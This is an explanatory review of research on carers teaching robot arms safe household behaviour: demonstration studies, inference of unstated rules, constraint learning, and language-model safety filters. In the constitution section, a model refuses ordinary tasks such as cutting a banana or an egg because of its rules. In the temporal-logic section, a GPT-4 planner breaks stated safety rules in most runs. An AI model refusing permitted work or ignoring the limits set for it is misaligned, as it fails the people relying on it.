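The rates can also be used to estimate how often a movement that people left uncorrected was a mistake. Without correction, the weak robot would have made 48 mistakes in 64 runs. People left about five of these uncorrected, along with nearly all of its 16 good runs, so about a quarter of the uncorrected movements were mistakes. For the competent robot, the figure is about 1%. By this calculation, people's silence is least reliable early in teaching, when the robot is still poor and the software has most to learn. Wang and colleagues instead report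 4.1% for the weak robot and 7.1% for the competent one, and advise more caution about silence when the robot is competent, but those figures do not fit their other results.

Movements that made the arm's goal obvious early did not make people significantly more accurate, although each combination of robot and movement style had only ten participants. Even the competent robot was wrong a quarter of the time, which gave people a reason to keep watching, so the experiment offers little guidance on how well someone would supervise an arm that makes a mistake once in a thousand deliveries.

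### Drawing an instruction instead of demonstrating it

Some systems avoid these difficulties by asking less of the user. In *AnyUser* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a person draws on a photograph of the room, for example an arrow along the path to mop or a box around the part of the table to wipe. The drawing specifies only the current task and does not teach the robot a lasting skill, so it gives no evidence that people who struggle to demonstrate would do better as teachers.

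The 32 participants who tried the system included ten people aged 65 to 80, seven who described themselves as poor with technology, and eight who used no words, to imitate people who cannot speak. After a short tutorial, each participant gave instructions for mopping around a table and for wiping part of a table while avoiding a cup.

The robots completed 96.4% of the tasks for seven people comfortable with technology, 93.8% for the group without words, 90.0% for the older group and 85.7% for the group with low technical skills. The group with low technical skills took about 68 seconds to give an instruction, compared with 50 for the group comfortable with technology, and needed slightly more attempts.

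Both tasks were short. In simulated homes, the system completed 75% of tasks with simple drawings and 47% of tasks with drawings that had six or more corners. According to the paper's introduction, 92% of older users succeeded within three attempts, compared with 48% using a conventional tablet menu, but the results do not include this comparison.

### Who took part and what counted as success

Older people are rare in these studies. Most participants were in their twenties or thirties, and many came from a university or research institute. Of the 16 people in *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)^2*, 13 were men, and all were between 22 and 40.

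| Study | Participants | Age | Closest thing to a safety measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moorman and colleagues | 48 | Mean 26 | Whether the scoop stayed level on its way to the mixing bucket |
| Wang and colleagues | 60, from a university community | Mean 28 | None |
| Bilal and colleagues | 36 beginners | Mean 26 | Distance between parts of the arm |
| Vanc and colleagues | 8 | 24 to 40 | Recordings judged too risky to replay repeatedly |
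| *Train your robot in AR* | 33 research-institute staff | 26 to 59 | None (virtual robot) |
| Richter and colleagues | 150, recruited online | 18 to 70 | None (virtual robot) |
| Yang and colleagues | 32 | Ten aged 65 to 80 | A task counted as complete only if the robot committed no safety violation |

None of these studies measured how close a taught robot came to a person or how hard it might have hit one. Vanc and colleagues came closest to counting dangerous lessons, judging about 4% of their 168 recordings unsafe because a replay could have damaged the robot or the test board. The people who made the recordings had received safety tips beforehand. The 4% is not an injury rate, since nobody was in the arm's way.

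Researchers also remove much of the danger before a study starts, as they should. Bilal and colleagues used no liquid in the pouring task and excluded anyone who felt uncomfortable or scared around robots. During Wang and colleagues' experiment, a researcher sat behind a curtain with an emergency stop within reach. Moorman and colleagues mention emergency stops only as a reason for pausing the clock that timed the teaching, and do not report how many there were or what caused them.

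A success score can even reward teaching a robot something dangerous. In *Train your robot in AR*, the robot asked yes-or-no questions to generalize from what it had seen, and correct answers raised the teacher's score. One participant knew that a microwave can heat an egg but would not recommend it, saying, "I was only asked if it could be used."

### Carers teaching at home

A single session of an hour or two may underestimate how well people can teach robots, because they improve with practice. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Aliasghari and colleagues, which found that people get better at guiding a robot by hand over several sessions. However, only 16 of the 33 people in *Train your robot in AR* used the system a second time, and neither their way of teaching nor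 their opinion of the robot changed significantly. They had little reason to return, since a virtual robot cannot do real tasks for them. A carer would have more to gain from persisting, but less free time to practise.

Moorman, Schalkwyk and their co-authors have designed a study with people much more like the carer. They plan to recruit nurses, doctors, therapists, relatives, friends and neighbours who look after older adults and have no background in robotics or computing. Participants will teach a pair of robot arms in a Georgia Tech research house, without a robotics expert coaching them.

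One group will make three visits. On the first, they will try to divide tasks into skills, then watch videos of how an expert divides and teaches the same tasks. On the second, they will teach assigned tasks with planning advice, headset previews and replays on the real arms. On the third, they will choose and teach household tasks of their own. The other group will skip the first visit so that the researchers can tell whether the training helps.

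The paper describes the design and reports no results. The researchers plan to measure how much of each task the arms complete, how accurately carers predict this, and how they rate the system's usability, their trust in it and their workload. The plan includes no measure of spills, collisions or near misses.

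## Can a robot work out rules its teacher never made clear?

When a carer steers a cup around a laptop three times, she gives the robot evidence of a rule she hasn't stated. Researchers call inferring a person's goals from their movements inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the behaviour that scores best under a given reward function, while the inverse method searches for the reward function behind observed behaviour. It can recover rules that a teacher follows consistently but never mentions. It does much worse with rules that she cares about but follows inconsistently while teaching, and beginners' demonstrations are rarely consistent.

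### From movements to a score

The software describes each movement with a list of numbers called features. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* carries a mug of coffee past a laptop and a person, and its four features are the distance to the laptop, the distance to the person, the height above the table and how upright the mug stays. An engineer can write the list, or a language model can propose one from a description of the task. The robot cannot learn a rule about anything missing from the list.

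The reward is a weighted sum of the features:

R(τ) = θ₁φ₁(τ) + θ₂φ₂(τ) + … + θₖφₖ(τ)

Here τ is a movement, φᵢ(τ) is the total value of feature i along it, and θᵢ is the weight the person gives that feature. Learning the reward means finding the weights.

Many sets of reward weights fit the same demonstrations, so the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem of inferring them ill-posed. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) gives an extreme case, a reward of zero for every movement, which explains anything a teacher does because all movements tie for best.

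The usual remedy is an assumption about how people choose, which *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sets out:

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible movements, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, but the options are all possible movements instead of just two. The software adjusts the weights until the formula's predicted average feature values match the averages in the demonstrations.

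Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cup can pass the laptop at 10, 35 or 60 cm and that the three routes are otherwise alike. With a weight of zero on distance, each route is equally likely and the predicted average is 35 cm. If the carer's three demonstrations pass at 60, 60 and 35 cm, their average is about 52 cm, so the software raises the weight until the predicted average matches, at about 1.24 for every 25 cm. The formula then gives the 60 cm route a probability of 73%, the 35 cm route 21% and the 10 cm route 6%, so the robot now prefers to keep the cup away from the laptop, although the carer never put that preference into words.

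Suppose her three demonstrations pass at 10, 35 and 60 cm. The average is 35 cm, which is what a weight of zero predicts, so the weight stays at zero and the robot plans as if the laptop were not there.

### Ignored or forgotten?

Zero may be correct, for example if the laptop is broken and the carer doesn't mind what happens to it. But she may have lost track of the laptop while watching the surface of the tea and the seated person's elbow.

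*Robots That Know What to Ask* represents both cases by giving each feature a second number, β, for how consistently the person attended to it while demonstrating:

P(τ) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + … + βₖθₖφₖ(τ))

Only the product of β and θ affects the probability. The laptop therefore drops out of the formula whether the carer does not care about it (θ is zero) or cares but forgot about it (β is zero), and her demonstrations look the same in both cases. More demonstrations given in the same distracted way would not help, because when β is zero every value of θ predicts her movements equally well. Standard methods assume that people attend to everything, so they treat inconsistency as a sign that a feature has little weight, which is the dangerous guess when the feature is part of a safety rule.

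The software can at least identify which features are in doubt. Someone who is carefully controlling a feature produces similar values each time. If the cup tilts by 2, 3 and 2 degrees in three demonstrations, the variance is 0.33. If it passes the laptop at 10, 35 and 60 cm, the variance is 625. The carer seems to have been controlling the cup's tilt but not its distance from the laptop.

However, the two variances have different units, so they cannot be compared directly. Measuring the distance to the laptop in metres, for example, reduces the variance of that distance to 0.0625, which is less than the variance of the tilt. Each feature needs its own standard for what counts as a large spread.

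The researchers get these standards by simulating teachers who care about some features and ignore the rest, covering every combination. They generate 20 demonstrations from each teacher, then repeatedly draw ten demonstrations and calculate the variance of every feature. This gives two reference distributions per feature, one for teachers who were controlling it and one for teachers who were not.

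The robot can then use Bayes' rule to estimate what the teacher was minding. Suppose that a tilt variance of 0.33 is 20 times as likely if she was minding the tilt, and a laptop variance of 625 is eight times as likely if she was not minding the laptop. These figures are also invented. If all four combinations start out equally likely, the probability that she minded the tilt but not the laptop is 20/21 × 8/9, or about 85%.

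A real table also holds things that nobody cares about, and their distances vary a lot. The researchers therefore had a language model, GPT-5.2, remove irrelevant features first. They told it to keep a feature only if a typical person would expect ignoring it to commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome, and to drop it when in doubt. The robot then doesn't ask the carer about apples. But if the bowl on the table holds the resident's tablets, the model doesn't have that information, and the robot will never ask about the bowl. *Masked IRL* (2025) gives its language model more information by supplying both the teacher's instruction and the demonstrations.

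The variance test can also fail in the other direction. A carer who always takes the same route out of habit keeps a steady distance from everything on the table, including things she has never thought about, and the software would probably count all of them as clearly taught. What people control can also change during a movement. *Shades of Success* (2026) describes methods that use consistency across demonstrations to track how the importance of each variable changes during the task. For the tea, the tilt matters throughout, but the distance to the laptop matters only in the middle.

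### Naming the missing feature

Once the software has picked out a doubtful feature, the robot names it in a fixed sentence ("I am uncertain how to handle", followed by the feature) and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. The software learns from both the old and new demonstrations but gives them different values of β. For the laptop, β is low in the old demonstrations and high in the new ones. For everything else it is the other way round, so the robot learns about the laptop from the new demonstrations and about tilt from the old ones.

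In simulation, a teacher gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features and then up to five more. The robot learned the teacher's preferences faster when it asked about the features its software had detected as neglected than when it asked about random ones, and it did nearly as well as a version given the right answer. The gain varied by feature. When the neglected feature was height above the table, the robot did well from the start, because movements that satisfied the other three goals also happened to stay low.

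In the user study, 12 people guided a real arm by hand, with and without this message. The researchers added each person's new demonstrations to a fixed starting set, learned the weights, and used the true weights to score the robot's preferred movements on a scale where 1 is the whole range from worst to best. Demonstrations given with the message raised the score by 0.021, or about 2% of the range. Those given without it lowered the score by 0.018 when people had no context and by 0.016 when they had only watched the robot's best attempt.

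In the main comparison, only the demonstrations that followed the message had separate values of β. When the researchers removed the separate values, the result for the message fell from +0.021 to −0.017, about the same as in the other two conditions. When they used separate values in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant, though the message still did slightly better. Most of the measured benefit therefore came from giving the software information about what people were attending to, and there is little evidence that the message led to better demonstrations.

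The researchers reply, fairly, that a robot is entitled to assume what someone is attending to only if it has just told them. Participants' own reports support this. After the message, most said they had emphasised the named feature, but after watching the robot, they often picked the wrong one.

The demonstrations changed in ways that matter for safety. The average distance from the named object barely moved (0.380 for the laptop with the message, 0.378 with no context) because people understood the message in two opposite ways. Some thought the robot wanted to see a comfortable working distance and moved closer, while others moved the arm as far away as they could. People also became less careful about everything the message didn't mention. When it was about the person, the spread in distances to the laptop was 3.4 times as large as with no context. The software allows for this by giving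 those features a low β, but the arm still passes the laptop during the lesson.

The study's conditions were easier than those in a real home. Participants had moderate experience with robots (4.2 on a scale of 1 to 7). They knew all four goals from the start and heard them again before each condition, so they would not leave out a rule because they hadn't thought of it. The message always named the right feature, so the study did not test the detection step on people's own mistakes. The robot also never asked whether the feature mattered, which the researchers suggest doing first. Someone who did not care about the laptop would probably still have demonstrated something careful if asked to focus on it.

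### Choosing between two movements

People who struggled to demonstrate a feature once may struggle again, so Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, had people choose between two movements instead of giving new demonstrations. The software starts from the same diagnosis. It keeps the weights for features that the person taught well, discards the weights for neglected ones, and holds those for irrelevant ones near zero. Then it picks the pair of movements that would be most informative to compare, usually two that differ in the neglected feature.

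Repeated choices between two routes that differ only in their distance from the laptop help a robot tell whether a carer doesn't mind about that distance or forgot to make clear that she does. If she doesn't mind, she chooses more or less at random, and would pick the route farther from the laptop five times out of five only about 3% of the time.

In simulation, the method beat standard preference learning by 13.0% on average after five questions. The biggest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in a scene where the arm carried a utensil and the simulated teacher had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them. However, when the software wrongly marked a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded a correct weight, and the robot did worse until it had relearned the weight from the teacher's answers. For example, an arm that a carer had taught to hold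 a cup level could become less reliable at doing so.

Twelve other people then answered ten questions per task. The corrected starting weights and a message naming the neglected feature each improved the learned reward, and using both improved it more. On a standard workload questionnaire, physical demand averaged 3.8, compared with 31.7 for the people who had given demonstrations by guiding an arm in the earlier study. The difference in overall workload was not statistically reliable. As before, the software had the correct diagnosis and participants knew the goals. Participants had also just watched three good movements, which a carer at home would not have seen.

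The message became less useful as the questions went on. In simulations with one neglected feature, asking people to focus only on that feature helped at first and then hurt, because their answers didn't show how to balance it against the other features. One participant was not "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature. The carer might have the same trouble, since a very wide detour round the laptop could bring the tea closer to the person.

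Participants watched the movements on a screen, because showing someone a bad option on a real robot arm means carrying it out. A safety filter would remove the bad options, but Merker and colleagues cite research suggesting that a reward learned only from acceptable options overvalues behaviour that people reject.

### Rules that allow no exceptions

A weighted sum always allows trade-offs. If the tea is late enough, a shortcut over the keyboard can score higher than a detour. Some rules should instead be hard limits, which rule out certain movements however well they score.

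The basic idea for inferring a hard limit is that if a shorter route was available and the teacher never took it, something probably forbids it. Scobee and Sastry turn this into a probability. If C is a set of forbidden movements and D is a set of N demonstrations, then

P(D | C) = [exp(R(τ₁)) × … × exp(R(τ_N))] / Z(C)ᴺ

provided that every demonstration obeys C. If any of them breaks it, the probability is zero. Z(C) adds up only the movements that C allows, so forbidding more movements makes Z(C) smaller and the demonstrations more probable. The most likely C is the one that removes the movements people would otherwise have been most expected to make, without removing anything the teacher did.

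Suppose there are three routes for the tea, scored only by length. The one over the laptop scores −1, the one close to the seated person −2 and a long detour −3. The carer takes the detour three times.

| Forbidden routes | Chance of taking the detour once | Chance of taking it three times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 0.07% |
| Past the person | 12% | 0.2% |
| Over the laptop | 27% | 1.9% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

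Forbidding the laptop route explains more of the teacher's behaviour than forbidding the route past the person, because people in a hurry would be more likely to take the laptop route. Forbidding both explains her behaviour perfectly. But by the same reasoning, the robot would also forbid any other route she had not used, however harmless. Scobee and Sastry recognise that, without restrictions, the most likely answer is always to ban everything outside the demonstrations. Their algorithm therefore considers only simple rules, each about a single place, action or feature. It adds them one at a time, starting with the one that explains most, and stops when the next would explain little more.

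A robot can still infer false rules. In a simulated grid, with fewer than ten demonstrations and a lenient stopping point, the predictions matched the demonstrations closely but many of the inferred rules were wrong. In another test, 16 volunteers walked across a floor with an obstacle in the middle. The software, which had already learned from walks without the obstacle, correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle but also marked three spots where there was nothing to avoid.

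Every demonstration must also obey a rule for the algorithm to learn it. If the carer once lets the cup cross the corner of the laptop, the algorithm can no longer learn the full rule and may learn a narrower one that leaves the corner unprotected.

The example also assumes that the carer wants the shortest route. If she likes to carry the cup along the window side, that preference explains the detour without any rule. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that different combinations of rewards and rules can explain the same demonstrations. Methods in this field therefore generally treat the reward as known and look for the smallest set of rules that fits the demonstrations.

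### Learning limits without breaking them

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds on Scobee and Sastry's formula. Methods of this kind alternate between estimating the rules and training a policy that obeys the estimate, until the policy behaves like the teacher. While the estimate is still wrong, the robot may break the real rule to learn it.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, avoid this by testing risky actions in a learned model. The software first learns from safe demonstrations to predict how the robot moves. It then makes small random changes to the teacher's actions and predicts where each would have led. If a changed version would have scored higher than the teacher's own, the software treats it as an example of rule-breaking and trains a network to mark such movements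 as forbidden.

On five simulated walking and running robots, this method reduced rule violations by between 34.6% and 96.8% compared with the main earlier method, which also needed data from robots that might have broken the rules. In the best case, violations fell from 87.5 to 2.8 steps in every 1,000. In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned and real forbidden areas averaged 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.43 for the earlier method. The robots still broke the rules sometimes, and the walking and running tasks used 50,000 recorded steps from expert policies, far more than a carer's three demonstrations.

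Zhang and colleagues prove that if the teacher's movement was the best possible one within the rules, any better-scoring alternative must break a rule. They do not expect this condition to hold exactly in practice, and it certainly does not hold for a carer. Anyone moving a cup by hand takes a slightly longer path than necessary, and the software could count every extra centimetre as evidence of a hidden rule.

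*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) describes a less strict algorithm, which weighs the reward for a step against an estimate of how safe it is. This keeps the robot from becoming too cautious, but it may accept some potentially unsafe steps. That is a poor tradeoff for tasks where a mistake could hurt someone, such as carrying hot tea.

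### When the teacher had another reason

People also avoid short routes because they cannot steer the robot along them. A joystick may control only some of an arm's directions at a time, so even an expert's movements are slow and jerky. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, argue that the usual ways of inferring a reward from demonstrations build these limits into the reward. Their method uses the demonstrations only to learn how to measure progress towards the goal, and lets the robot look for quicker ways to get there. With this method, a real arm completed a pick-and-place task in 12 seconds, compared with 100 seconds for a robot that copied the demonstrations.

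When a teacher does not take a short cut, Zhang and colleagues treat it as forbidden, while Li and colleagues assume the teacher was unable to take it. Each approach works in its own experiments, where the researchers knew which explanation was true. The carer's detour could have either explanation. A robot that looks for quicker routes may unlearn her rule if she was steering round the laptop on purpose, and a robot that looks for hidden rules may stop using half the table if she was struggling with the joystick.

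Missing a real rule is usually worse than inferring one that doesn't exist, since a needless detour only delays the tea. But an imaginary rule can also cause harm, because an arm that is barred from half the table has less room to move the cup away when the seated person leans forward.

Better demonstrations would reduce the guesswork. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) describes software that chooses where the next demonstration should start and end. It finds the least certain part of the forbidden region's suspected boundary, then picks two points so that the best route between them should run along that part. In simulation and with a seven-jointed arm, this located the region more accurately than starting and ending at random points. The robot might ask the carer to carry the cup from one side of the laptop to the other, and she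 would not need to know why. But the method still assumes that each demonstration is about as short and smooth as the rules allow.

### Marking some examples as wrong

The methods so far learn only from what the teacher did, but a teacher can also show the robot what not to do. In *Using Causal Analysis to Learn Specifications from Task Demonstrations* (Angelov, Hristov and Ramamoorthy, 2019), people guided a robot arm carrying a pepper shaker across a table of plates, bowls, cutlery and glasses. Each person played a careful user, who avoided every object, a normal user, who avoided only glasses, or an aggressive user, who avoided nothing. They gave both good and bad examples for their role, and a neural network learned to tell the good ones from the bad. On new scenes, it was right 72% of the time after training on one example per scene and 99% after training on nine.

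The researchers then tested which objects affected each learned rule by adding an object to the picture of the table and measuring what share of random paths the network still accepted. For the careful type, adding any object cut the share from 43% to between 27% and 31%. For the normal type, only a glass made a clear difference, cutting it from 62% to 48%. For the aggressive type, no object made a clear difference. This is a causal test, because only the object changes. Adding a laptop to the picture could show whether the carer's robot has learned anything about laptops. The test covers only the network, though, so it can't distinguish a rule the network failed to learn from one the carer does not have.

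Angelov, Hristov and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *From Demonstrations to Task-Space Specifications*, turned such rules into distances that a motion planner can use. The required distance is no larger than the distance in a good example and larger than the distance in a bad one, so more examples of either kind can narrow the range. The range can still remain wide. For one participant, the distance to keep from one object was between 37 and 135 pixels in the overhead image.

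If the carer marks only the 10 cm pass among her three demonstrations as a mistake, she no longer appears to be ignoring the laptop. The robot has to keep the cup more than 10 cm away, and 35 cm is certainly enough. She could narrow that range by moving an empty cup past the laptop at 20 cm and marking that pass as good or bad.

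## Can a robot turn everyday instructions into safe behaviour?

Most people would rather tell a robot what to do than demonstrate a task repeatedly or grade its movements. A carer who says "bring her the tea" expects the robot to fill in what she has left unsaid. It has to work out who "her" is if two women are in the room, which mug holds the tea and where to put it down. It also has to know that the mug must stay upright, that a laptop is in the way and that the seated person sometimes leans forward. Finally, it has to recognise when not to obey, for example if the person has fallen asleep.

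A large language model can supply some of these rules without any demonstrations, because its training text covers spilled drinks, scalds and ruined laptops. The hard part is turning that general knowledge into a safe movement across a particular table.

### From a sentence to a movement

Most systems take four steps. A language model, or a vision-language model that also takes camera images, breaks the request into actions such as "grasp the mug" and "carry it to the chair". The same model or another one works out which rules apply in the room. Software then finds the objects named in each rule and turns the rule into something a machine can check, such as a region the mug may not enter. Finally, a safety filter checks each intended action against the rules and changes or blocks any that would break them.

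*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example very close to the carer's. The software gives a language model two facts: the arm is holding a cup of water, and there is a laptop in the scene. The model returns three answers, and the software turns each into a constraint. The first is that "above" is an unsafe position relative to the laptop, so the software makes that region forbidden. The second is that the arm should take care near the laptop, so the software limits how fast the arm may approach the forbidden region. The third is that the arm should not rotate the cup freely, so the software restricts how the gripper may turn.

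Tsai and colleagues list six links between a person's wish and the physical outcome. All six lie along this route, and a mistake at an early step carries through to the end. For example, if the camera software labels a laptop as a book, the filter will not protect the laptop.

### Leaving it to the model's judgement

The simplest design relies on the model's own judgement of whether an action is a good idea, with no separate rule or filter. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works and tried to improve it by starting the model's prompt with a "constitution", a list of principles in plain language.

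They generated most of their constitutions automatically. Given a photograph of an ordinary home or office, one model suggested a dangerous change, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw. Another model edited the picture, and the first wrote rules to prevent harm in the new scene. Software then merged the rules. To amend a rule, it invented a situation in which the rule gives a bad answer and rewrote the rule to handle it. For example, a robot that must never injure a human being could not perform surgery, so the amended rule requires it to minimise harm.

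In the ASIMOV test, the model judges whether an instruction is undesirable in a scene that is described or shown to it. Human raters supply the correct answers. In a stress test, the researchers also reversed the model's sense of good and bad to see how much protection the written rules gave on their own.

| Rules in the prompt | Agreement with people | Agreement in the stress test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
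| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated and amended rules | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's headline figure is an average of 84.3%. A carer's robot would normally run with its values intact, though, and in that condition the best constitution added only about four points. Even that comparison favours the constitution, because the model without rules had to judge whether an instruction was desirable, which is a vaguer question than whether it broke a rule. A much shorter constitution of 929 characters did slightly better in ordinary use, at 88.8%, but scored only 61.3% in the stress test. Long, specific rules seem to matter most when the model's own judgement is bad.

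Long sets of rules also cause problems. The 128 amended rules run to about 298,000 characters, the length of a short novel. This slows the model down, and no carer will read them all. Rules can also make the model object to ordinary tasks. In a live demonstration, it objected to someone cutting a banana because one of its rules protected fragile objects. It also objected to cutting an egg because it considered the egg a living thing, which Sermanet and colleagues treat as a moral disagreement and not an error. A rule against moving hot liquids towards people would stop the carer's robot from ever delivering tea.

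Judging an instruction is also easier than acting on it. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models on written scenes based on hospital injury reports. Three of the best models in September 2025 picked the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. Another test gave models a robot's physical limits, such as a maximum load of 10 kg per arm, and asked them to point to the objects in a picture that the robot could safely handle. Depending on the model, between 38.6% and 75% of the answers broke those limits. Models also did worse with video than with text, and the small, fast versions that could run on board a robot generally did worse than the large ones.

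So a model may correctly say that tea scalds and still choose a bad place to put the mug down.

### Translating rules into logic

When somebody can state a rule, a program can enforce it without relying on the planner to remember it. Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, built a system that does this with temporal logic. Suppose the carer says "don't pick up the mug before the lid is on". A language model picks out the objects and conditions, replaces them with placeholders ("don't do A before B"), translates the pattern and puts the names back:

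¬grabbed(mug) W lidded(mug)

A program combines all the rules into an automaton, a map of the permitted situations and the permitted moves between them. Each time the planner proposes an action, the program works out which situation would follow. If the map does not allow it, the program blocks the action and a language model sends the planner an explanation. A planner that proposed grabbing the mug would receive a message that the lid isn't on yet, and would probably fetch the lid next.

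The researchers gave a four-legged robot with an arm two tasks, such as delivering a book to a bookshelf, with up to ten rules each. When the rules were only in the planner's prompt, the robot completed the task in 98% of runs but obeyed every rule in only 34%. With more than five rules, it broke at least one in every run. With the automaton, it also completed the task in 98% of runs but broke no rules. The automaton also stopped the robot when the rules contradicted the task, whereas the other planners continued and broke the rules.

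The planner was GPT-4, a 2023 model, and newer models probably follow stated rules much better. The software agents that Huang and colleagues tested in 2026 obeyed rules 98.7% of the time when the rules were stated in full. A separate check may therefore add less now than it did with GPT-4, although a few failures in a hundred are still a lot for a robot that makes tea every day.

The perfect record also depended on help that a household would not have. The software had direct access to the state of every object, so it never had to work out from a camera whether a lid was on. Logic experts wrote the rules and checked each translation, and Yang and colleagues relied on this when they reported that 100% of runs were safe. In simulated homes, without the experts' check, the share of safe runs fell to 94% on tasks with household objects and 84% on tasks that involved moving between rooms. Task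 success when moving between rooms fell from 98% to 76%, because the software had mistranslated some of the rules.

A carer could not find such a mistake by reading the formula. The researchers leave for future work a way for untrained users to confirm a rule through conversation. The carer also still has to think of the rule before it can be translated.

### Reading rules from the scene

Software can derive safety rules from the scene, so the carer does not have to remember them. In the system built by Brunke and colleagues, cameras produce a three-dimensional map of labelled objects, and a language model evaluates each object in turn together with whatever the arm is holding. For example, the arm may not pass over a laptop while holding a cup of water, but it may while holding a dry sponge.

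To build the forbidden region, the software copies the points that make up the laptop, moves the copy up beyond the arm's reach and fits a smooth shape around both. A function g measures where the gripper is relative to that shape. It is below 1 inside, exactly 1 on the surface and above 1 outside, so the rule is simply g ≥ 1. For the simplest shape, a stretched ball,

g = (x/a)² + (y/b)² + (z/c)²

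where x, y and z are the gripper's distances from the centre of the region and a, b and c are the region's half-widths.

As an invented example, suppose the region extends 25 cm to each side of the laptop's centre and 150 cm above and below it. A gripper 30 cm to the side, level with the centre, gives (30/25)² = 1.44, which is allowed. At 20 cm it gives 0.64, which is not. Raising the gripper 60 cm only increases this to 0.80, so carrying the tea high over the keyboard is still not allowed. The calculation uses the gripper's position, not the mug's, so the region has to be wide enough to allow for a mug that sticks out.

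However, "above" is a crude description of danger. If the laptop sits under a shelf, water spilled on the shelf may not reach it. *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (Lee, Guo and Kavraki, 2026) replaces the fixed word with a graded score. A large model rates the risk from 0 to 1 in each of six directions around the laptop. Software then measures the shortest path through open air from the mug to the laptop. It lowers the rating if that path is much longer than a straight line, and also lowers the risk as the path gets longer.

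With the researchers' settings, a rating of 0.8 and a fading distance of 20 cm, a mug 20 cm above an uncovered laptop has a risk cost of about 24. If a shelf between them makes the path from the mug to the laptop 80 cm long, the cost drops to about 0.003.

The planner weighs this penalty against the length and smoothness of the movement, so it can still choose a risky route if every alternative is worse. The same is true of robots that use weighted rewards inferred from demonstrations. Near-certain dangers carry very large but finite penalties. Close to the laptop, a rating of 0.99 gives a penalty of about 134,000, compared with 40 for a rating of 0.8. In three simulated household scenes, including one with a cup of water and a laptop, the planned paths had less exposure to risk than paths that only avoided collisions. The software received the correct name and position of every object, which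 a home camera would not always provide.

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes the CORE system and tests it from camera input to robot movement. The robot starts with only general guidance, such as following pedestrian social norms. A vision-language model uses the camera image to list safe and unsafe places, for example "on the floor" as safe and "around the wet-floor sign" as unsafe. Other software marks those places in the image and transfers them to a map of 20 cm squares. Each square keeps a count of safe and unsafe sightings, and the robot may enter it if at least half were safe.

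The researchers ran 60 simulated trials in a warehouse, a hospital and a residential area. In half of them, the robot's ordinary controller steered it somewhere it should not go, such as behind a line of traffic cones.

| Where the robot's rules came from | Success when the route was safe | Success when the route was unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers supplied the correct rules | 100% | 96.6% |
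| CORE inferred them from the camera | 96.6% | 93.3% |
| A language model wrote them before the robot set off | 93.3% | 16.6% |
| No rules except avoiding obstacles | 100% | 0% |

Rules that a model wrote in advance were almost useless here because they covered only obvious hazards. This is good evidence for working out rules on the spot. The engineer's list may have the same weakness, since somebody has to write it before seeing the house.

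On the real four-legged robot, CORE succeeded in 26 of 30 trials, with 13 successes on the 15 safe routes and 13 on the 15 unsafe ones. One failure came from a rule that was too strict. In the other three, the software put a boundary in the wrong place or misrecognised something.

Speed could be a bigger problem in the tea example. The vision-language model took 4.1 seconds per image and got the rules right for 88% of 100 test images. In 4.1 seconds, an arm moving at 25 cm a second travels about a metre, so it could cross the table before the model had processed one image. A smaller model took 2.2 seconds but got only 75% right. Some of CORE's simulated failures happened because the model missed a hazard at a critical moment and recognised it too late.

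Ravichandran and colleagues also calculate that at least 90% of the robot's journeys will stay out of unsafe areas. They assume that the robot starts with four metres of safe space around it, that it detects hazards at the rate measured on the test images, and that no map update suddenly makes its current position unsafe. A robot working at a kitchen table would not have four metres of safe space, and a person leaning forward could suddenly make its position unsafe.

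### Choosing written rules before planning

*A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method that keeps a library of safety rules in plain text and selects the relevant ones before the planner starts. A vision-language model describes the scene in words, and a small network compares the description and the task with each rule. The planner then receives the task, the picture and the selected rules.

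Selecting the right rules matters because most rules do not apply most of the time. A rule about knives can be close in meaning to the task of clearing a table, but it is irrelevant if there are no knives on the table. On 150 new combinations of task and scene, with 93 rules to choose from, the network found only 37.5% of the rules that applied. A standard search for text with a similar meaning found 24.3% when it could return the same number of rules. The network chose exactly the right set of rules in only four of the 150 cases.

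A second model, the inspector, therefore checks every plan before the robot moves. If a plan fails, the inspector rewrites the list of rules and the planner tries again. After three failures, the robot calls a person. The best of the three inspectors made the right pass-or-fail decision 97.7% of the time on 30 new scenes, but its full correction matched the expected one only 67.1% of the time.

When the inspector identifies a missing rule, another model reviews the correction. If that model approves it, the rule joins the library, and both the network and the inspector learn from the case. In a test on 50 scenes, split into five batches of ten, people judged the final plan safe and complete in three scenes of the first batch, then four, two, two and five. These results are too few and too uneven to show steady improvement.

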